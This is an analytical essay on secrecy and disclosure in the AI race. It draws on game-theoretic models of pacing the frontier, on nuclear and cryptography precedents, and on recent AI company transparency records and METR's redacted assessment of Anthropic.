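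In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development enough for safety research to keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms could do this voluntarily. The paper assumes two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle, and pacing means that both firms develop at exactly speed g.

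The analysis then adds a lag, L, between when a firm builds a model and when it releases it. Rivals see the model only on release, so a firm that secretly breaks the agreement and races can build up a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone reacts. The rival then starts racing too but never catches up, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

Invented numbers show how much the lag matters. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 45 per cent. Safety research moves half as fast as development can, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. If the yearly rate of disaster is constant whenever capability outruns safety, Fudenberg and Koh's conditions give these limits:

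| Yearly rate of disaster | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 per cent | Pacing cannot last at any lag |
| 5 per cent | 1.4 years |
| 10 per cent | 3.8 years |
| 20 per cent | 12 years |
| 25 per cent or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when firms consider the technology moderately dangerous. If they consider it fairly safe, they race even when they can see all of each other's progress. If they consider it very dangerous, fear of a disaster restrains them without any monitoring. In the middle case, an outside evaluator who works within a company and reports on its unreleased models could make pacing possible by shortening the lag before rivals learn of its progress. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so firms that expect each other to race will still do so.

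Secrecy about capabilities can make an uncontrolled race safer, but it can also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep. A government that sees no prospect of an agreement may have a good case for hiding what it can do, while one that hopes for an agreement could lose it through the same secrecy.

### What each state would rather hide or show

States usually keep secrets to affect who wins the race, rather than to minimise the risk for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this motive, because in it the most capable team wins whatever the teams know, and information changes only the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) represents the motive by defining a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures the rivalry. If safety work slows a state down, each state with these preferences does less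 of it than would be best for all. Such a state would also keep a useful discovery secret, even if sharing it made both countries safer, provided that the rival gained enough capability from it.

States have several reasons to hide their capabilities. Publishing a result may help a rival copy it, and showing that something is possible may persuade others to try. A state may also fear that a rival will attack if it sees the balance of power about to shift. Weak states sometimes arm in secret to get a better bargain later. South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had built six by 1990. The United States became suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy spared South Africa a harsher response without setting off a race with its rivals.

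Other motives favour openness. A state can deter attackers only if they know about its weapons. This is one reason to test weapons publicly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953. Publicly achieving something first also brings prestige, as Sputnik did for the Soviet Union. A state may also be open to reassure others. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries open their nuclear facilities to inspection and get help with civilian nuclear technology in return.

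These motives can lead a state to do the opposite of what would be safest for everyone. When two states are nearly level in a decisive race, it would be safer if neither knew how close the race was, but the state slightly ahead has reason to show its strength for prestige and deterrence. When one state is far behind, it would often be safer if both knew, but the trailing state has strong reasons to hide its weakness or, like Khrushchev, to boast. Once a state has been caught bluffing, its rivals may not believe its honest disclosures either.

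In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took the unusual step of publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. His stated reason was reassurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that laboratories use such figures to set common limits on capability. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief scientist published his own company's figures in response, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Chinese laboratories can also read these published figures.

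### Which assumptions fit AI in 2026

In both static models, a race is safest when nobody knows even their own capability, but this is no longer possible. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, and Kaplan writes that they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be.

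Rivals' knowledge of each other lies somewhere between the private and public cases. Anyone can test a released model, but not one that a company uses only internally. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 found three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026, and reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. The August model was still unreleased in early December, which implies a lag of more than three months. Outsiders also misjudge how companies get their results. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in the same article, said that people tend to overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models.

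This makes the model with a release lag the best fit of the four, but it makes the doubtful assumption that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well AI can stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A hidden system that speeds up research makes cheating more rewarding than Fudenberg and Koh assume. But it could also cause a disaster inside the company, and a firm that feared this would have more reason to keep to the agreement.

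Decisiveness is the hardest quantity to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for a method and high once they have found one. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could forecast when they would have one. By this standard, the race to build the next language model is fairly decisive, because developers are improving a known method and can predict much of the result.

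How decisive a race for lasting power over other states would be depends on how much a lead of a few months would matter. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will think the race is highly decisive and find an argument for secrecy in Emery-Xu and colleagues' results, while someone who expects gradual progress will find an argument for openness.

Companies in both countries run powerful models, and a laggard's model can cause harm too, so the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter fits AI competition poorly. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. When enmity is high, both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Careless laggards also add to the danger directly.

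It is also unclear who would have to agree to limits on capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, which calls for laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each further step. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each government to know what its own companies had built. Pretraining loss would give them only part of this information because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable.

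## What earlier rivalries did to science: nuclear weapons and cryptography

The United States has had to decide before how much of a militarily useful science to keep secret. It built a system of secrecy around nuclear physics during the Second World War and kept it through the Cold War. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials tried to restrain university research in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, but largely failed. The Soviet Union was the main rival in both cases, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

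### How physicists came to censor themselves

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release a large amount of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. He feared that Germany would build it first. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing.

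Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the suggestion with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to delay the group's papers because his colleagues wanted to. Szilard and his friends then proposed that journals register papers on fission, so that their writers got credit, but delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed.

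Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, refused to join the pact. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared that others would publish first. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. Within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. Competition worked against secrecy here because academic scientists compete by publishing.

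Publication on fission stopped in France, Germany and Britain when war broke out in September 1939, but in the neutral United States the government declined to act. An admiral told the physicists in April 1940 that they could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee of physicists soon controlled what American journals published on fission, without government participation. The withheld papers came out in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

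Two of the withheld results were especially valuable. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes graphite good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner had worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany decided not to make a full effort to build a bomb, so better reactor data might not have been enough.

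The halt in publication was also a clue to the secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union do the same.

### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

Civilian scientists also introduced the wartime rule that nobody should learn more than their own task required. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this practice, called compartmentalisation, to the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt set up in June 1940. Its leaders wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, then enforced the rule strictly. This delayed the work significantly at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental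 chain reaction at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Groves hid the project from Americans as well as foreigners. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), describes his fear that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate the project's leaders after the war. This concern may have drawn attention away from Soviet spies. Officials could also use the secrecy that rivalry between states had justified to escape control at home.

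### Information that is born secret

After the war many scientists wanted basic research to be free again. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have restricted technical information about nuclear energy but left basic science open. Congress found it hard to separate the two, and in early 1946 it also learned that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada and the United States. The final law restricted nearly everything by creating a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

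Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless the government releases it, whereas other government information becomes classified when an official decides it should be. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". The rule applies even if the government did not pay for the work or know about it. As Quist points out, a private researcher could make a discovery and then lose the right to possess it for lack of a security clearance.

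The government has used this power over private work only occasionally. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency the Act put in charge of nuclear energy, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges at the AEC's request. In 2001 the energy secretary classified privately developed information on enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the policy behind such decisions constitutionally questionable.

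The only publisher to fight the law in court was *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned in 1979 to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance or access to secret documents. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the law. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government had itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings, since readers could infer from a lawsuit that he got something right.

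Congress loosened the system because companies could not build nuclear power stations without access to classified data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it easier to declassify data, and the AEC began to give businesses access permits. But the born-secret rule outlasted the wartime emergency and the Cold War. Wellerstein warns scientists in other fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

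### The Oppenheimer hearing

The 1946 Act also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who was to have access to Restricted Data. A physicist who lost his clearance could no longer do weapons research or advise the government on it.

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later chaired the AEC's main committee of scientific advisers. In 1949 the committee opposed developing a hydrogen bomb. Supporters of the bomb argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, and President Truman sided with them in January 1950. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme at that time.

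The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and held a closed hearing the following spring. The charges covered his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the FBI had tapped his conversations with his lawyers, who were not allowed to see much of the evidence. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him. They found "fundamental defects" in his character, but did not accuse him of disloyalty or of leaking secrets.

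In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) decision to strip J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance. The US Department of Energy (2022) said the process was flawed and violated the AEC's own regulations. Granholm concluded in her order that the AEC's leaders had wanted to discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons (quoted in the Prince George Citizen's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*).

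The Oppenheimer hearing supports part of the causal claim. Officials had set up the vetting to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, and they used it to remove the best-known critic of a decision about the arms race. But domestic politics also contributed a great deal. The hearing took place at the height of Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged communists, and Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had a personal feud with Oppenheimer.

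Vetting could also help the rival directly. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, after unproven allegations of spying. He went on to build missiles for China.

### What the Soviet Union learned anyway

The army listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that its security officers caught no spies there. At least three people at the laboratory were passing secrets to Moscow. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, who supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British and American intelligence identified him only in 1949, with the help of decrypted Soviet cables.

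The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, used the American plutonium design. Officials at the time thought spying had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. According to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, AEC chairman Gordon Dean gave that range for Fuchs alone in 1950. In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* estimated that Fuchs and three others had together saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The committee assumed that one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, had told Moscow everything he knew, though it had no proof that he had spied before he fled there in 1950.

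Historians with access to Soviet sources still disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin thinks spying may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, although it surely reduced their uncertainty. Wellerstein considers the saving hard to quantify because the Soviet scientists redid all the work independently.

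The disagreement is partly about what slowed the Soviet project down. Knowing how a bomb works was a small part of the task. In an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2018), Holloway said more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951, about half of them in mining or prospecting for uranium. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. According to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, this saved them a year on their first reactor, so the find may have helped almost as much as the information from Fuchs.

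The Americans also published a good deal. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released an official history by Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Groves approved the release partly to show thousands of former employees what they could talk about. Soviet engineers used the book as a checklist of problems to solve.

Secrecy also made it harder for Americans to judge Soviet progress. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In late 1945 Groves gave estimates that ranged from 5 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, with much less access to secret information, wrote in 1946 that it would take about five years. A year before the 1949 test, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date. Groves's secret knowledge that he controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium made him overconfident,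 but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

Secrecy may have delayed the Soviet bomb a little, but could not prevent it. Groves might have been satisfied with a delay. Wellerstein notes that the better-informed generals saw secrecy as a way to raise a rival's costs and gain time.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

Under the 1946 Act, the government owned the technology. Nobody could possess the material for bombs without the AEC's permission. The US Congress also cancelled private patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear weapons or their material, with compensation for the owners. The 1954 Act let companies own reactors under licence and gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of encouraging a nuclear power industry and making sure that it was safe.

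Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one reason for the haste. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won a "nuclear power race". Electricity companies were less eager, since coal was cheap and an accident could ruin them.

The AEC's two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 its own safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC withheld their report from the public and approved construction anyway. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

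Reactors were also hard to insure. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. When researchers updated the study in the mid-1960s, their estimates were worse, and the AEC did not publish them until 1973.

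By then critics described the AEC as captured by the industry. A federal court had ruled in 1971 that it was not properly weighing the environmental effects of new power stations. At hearings that began in 1972, several of the AEC's own experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the agency assumed.

In the 1950s, the pressure to develop nuclear power came mostly from the government. Officials wanted it before companies did, and offered insurance and subsidies to bring them in. The argument that the industry captured its regulator is stronger from the mid-1960s, when manufacturers and utilities had invested heavily in reactors and stricter rules would have cost them money. Even then, it is hard to distinguish industry influence from an agency's belief in its own mission.

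In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and safety of civilian reactors, and another agency took over research, promotion and weapons. Quist says one major purpose was to separate regulation from promotion. Another, prompted by the 1973 oil crisis, was to put research on all kinds of energy under a single agency. Congress made the split long before the Cold War ended, so a government can take regulation away from a technology's promoters while a rivalry continues.

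### The NSA and the universities

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) had little competition in American cryptography. This began to change as banks and other businesses came to rely on computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient has the key to decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this.

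The NSA worried that published research might reveal weaknesses in American codes and help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1975 the agency told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university research, that only the NSA had the authority to fund work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers could find no law giving the NSA that authority.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society that its members might break arms export laws if they discussed cryptography at international meetings. The NSA denied having prompted the letter. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend Hellman in court but was less sure about his students, so Hellman presented their papers himself at a conference that October, and nobody was prosecuted.

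The NSA then turned to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers its disclosure harmful to national security. Breaking an order can mean two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received another for a telephone scrambler that he and his partners had developed with their own money. Both protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. The law remains in force, and roughly 6,000 orders were in effect in the early 2020s.

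Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, suggested in 1978 that the agency should have the same authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over atomic research. That would have made new codes secret from the moment they were created. Congress did not pass such a law, and in 1981 a group of academics and NSA officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

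The weakness of a voluntary system became obvious in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By the early 1980s the dispute had spread to other sciences. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, warned scientists to accept voluntary review or face harsher laws. That August the Defense Department's objections led researchers to withdraw about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego.

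In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The report confirmed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came through universities and open publications. It recommended leaving most research open and relying on "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research. It would have allowed limited restrictions only in a few fields where an idea had a direct military use, could quickly be put into practice, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit, and was not available from less careful countries.

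President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of September 1985. The policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. In principle, officials could no longer rely on informal pressure to control unclassified work. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

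NSDD-189 is strong evidence against a simple link between rivalry and secrecy. Reagan signed it during a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. His administration wanted to win that competition as much as any before it, but accepted the argument that open science helped the United States more than it helped its rival.

### Why openness largely won

Export law still treated encryption software as a weapon. After the encryption program PGP spread abroad, the government put its author, Philip Zimmermann, under criminal investigation for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because books were legal to export.

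In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program without a licence. He argued that computer code is speech. A district court agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in May 1999, but then withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. In April 2000, an appeals court in another case held that the constitution protects source code.

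The courts were only one of several pressures. Software companies complained that they were losing sales, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The companies' complaint was a commercial version of the rivalry argument, and it was largely true. Customers also needed strong encryption to shop and bank online, so the industry probably hadn't captured its regulators, even though it got what it lobbied for. The end of the Cold War probably helped too, but it cannot explain the retreats of 1978 and 1985.

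The secrets were also hard to keep. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented public-key cryptography by 1974 and told nobody outside the intelligence world until 1997. Academics found it on their own a few years after GCHQ did, with little more than pencil and paper.

Secrecy lasted longer when a company cooperated. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. Only a few employees of one firm knew the secret, and the NSA probably could not have imposed the same silence on universities.

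### Which precedent AI resembles

| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology | The government, which let companies own civilian reactors from 1954 | The NSA at first, then also universities and companies | Companies |
| How many could make it | A few states with large industries | Anyone with the training and a computer | Few can train a leading model, but many can run a copy |
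| Whether civilians needed it | Not the weapons, but power companies needed reactor data | Yes, for banking and online trade | Yes, for software, research and office work |
| What a thief still needed | Uranium or plutonium and the plants to make it | Almost nothing | Chips to run the stolen weights |

AI most resembles nuclear technology in how few organisations can build it. Advanced chips now resemble uranium in the 1940s, because a government can count them and restrict their sale. But Groves's near-monopoly on uranium lasted only until the Soviet Union found its own. Controlling the material also worked better while the design was secret. Soviet spies provided a design for a plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union's low-grade ore could supply plutonium more easily than enriched uranium.

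AI is closer to cryptography than to nuclear weapons in who owns it and how widely civilians use it. A born-secret rule for AI would affect companies with many customers and much more political influence than the physicists of 1946 had. Congress had to loosen the nuclear rules as soon as a civilian industry wanted to use the information, and AI already has such an industry. Open-weight models are as easy to copy as encryption software was. It is less clear whether American courts would protect them the same way, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code.

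AI differs from both precedents in that the companies that make frontier models often prefer to keep their methods secret. Joliot, Hellman and Bernstein all wanted to publish, and the government or their colleagues had to persuade them not to. Gordin notes that today's secrecy is corporate rather than military. NSDD-189 does not counter it, because the directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and expressly excludes research that a company keeps for its own use.

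## Why AI companies publish less, and how much of this rivalry between states explains

AI companies used to publish much more. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and competitors were free to copy it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish. But in January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. This was more than six years before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

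### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. It published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, because it feared people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

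OpenAI withheld far more about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size and design, the computing power, the training data and the training method. It gave two reasons, neither of which mentioned a foreign state: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever, by then the chief scientist, told the news site The Verge that competition was so far the more important reason.

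The dates don't show whether rivalry between states or commercial competition caused AI companies to publish less, because both intensified at almost the same time. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### What companies disclose now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of this fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only 9 stayed the same. The number of companies that prepared their own reports for the index also fell, from 14 to 7. But some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy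 it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index also shows which subjects companies avoid. The table gives the percentage of available points that seven developers earned on four of them.

| Developer | Flagship model's weights | Computing power | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open | 44 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba | Open | 11 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
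| Meta | Open | 22 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | Closed | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| xAI | Closed | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each subject has only four to nine questions, so small differences mean little. But Meta's results look more like those of the two Chinese companies than like OpenAI's. Whether a company publishes its models' weights is a better predictor of what it discloses than its nationality, partly because anyone with the weights can work out a model's size and design.

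Anthropic and OpenAI say a good deal about risks but hide how they build their models. Safety documents have also become more common. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks. But outsiders often can't check companies' test results. According to Wan and colleagues, no company discloses enough for others to reproduce its tests of its model's safeguards.

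### Commercial, safety and national-security motives

Companies give commercial, safety and national-security reasons for secrecy, and keeping a single secret can serve all three. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the rivalry between the United States and China has made disclosure seem like a security weakness, and that companies use this argument to protect a commercial asset. It is easier to tell the motives apart by looking at whom a company withholds information from.

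| Main motive | Whom the company would keep in the dark | What it would still share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | All competitors, at home and abroad | Whatever attracts customers and investors |
| Safety | Anyone who might misuse the knowledge or race ahead with it | Warnings and safety methods, even with competitors |
| National security | Foreign states and companies | Methods, with its own government and trusted domestic companies |

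Most of the evidence favours the commercial motive. American developers all face the same foreign rival, yet their scores on the transparency index range from 14 for xAI to 95 for IBM. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's own choice. They also identify two commercial pressures against it. Companies may see their computing power as an advantage over competitors, and copyright lawsuits discourage them from revealing their training data. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

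IBM's openness is weak evidence against national-security motives, because its models are small and a foreign laboratory would learn little from them. Midjourney is a better test because it makes images, which have little military use, yet it scored 14, the same as xAI.

Google DeepMind's publication policy also looks commercially motivated. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to keep its competitive edge. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than OpenAI's, a reluctance that would be hard to defend as protection against China.

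AI researchers mostly expect commercial reasons to dominate companies' decisions to withhold models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether companies would release models able to do AI research. The most common reason they gave for keeping such models internal was to avoid helping competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Researchers mentioned scarce computing power in ten interviews and security or the spread of dangerous abilities in six. The sample is small, drawn from 182 researchers invited, and the answers are predictions about companies' behaviour.

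Some decisions do fit a national-security motive. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about profit would be less likely to give up that much, although the ban also made it harder for Chinese competitors to distil Anthropic's models. Rivalry between states thus seems to explain some limits on who may use a model, but commercial competition is enough to explain most of the secrecy about methods.

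### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

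Anthropic's explanation fits all three motives. "Other AI developers" include OpenAI, a commercial competitor, and DeepSeek, a commercial competitor that is also foreign. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would not want to speed up either of them. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it showed the redacted passages to American competitors but not to foreign ones, or published them once the methods were out of date.

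The case also shows why safety findings are hard to publish without revealing methods. To judge whether AI research is about to run out of control, outsiders need to know which parts of the work AI already does well and what still holds it back. A competitor could use the same facts to decide where to focus.

This problem doesn't explain everything that Anthropic kept from the public. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

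A competitor could do little with that extra detail, but the public could have used it, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

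Anthropic gave METR far more access than companies usually allow, and let it publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

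### Models that stay inside the company

A company can keep a model internal without hiding how it works, and vice versa. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources. The sources told her that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

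A model that speeds up research may be worth more to a company as an internal tool than as a product, so holding it back may not be a financial sacrifice for safety. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested that $100,000 of computing power could do work for which a company would pay AI researchers $1 million. Others expected companies to release such models anyway, mostly because they need revenue to satisfy investors. The employees in Mills's report also fear that executives will put profit first and release models rather than hold them back.

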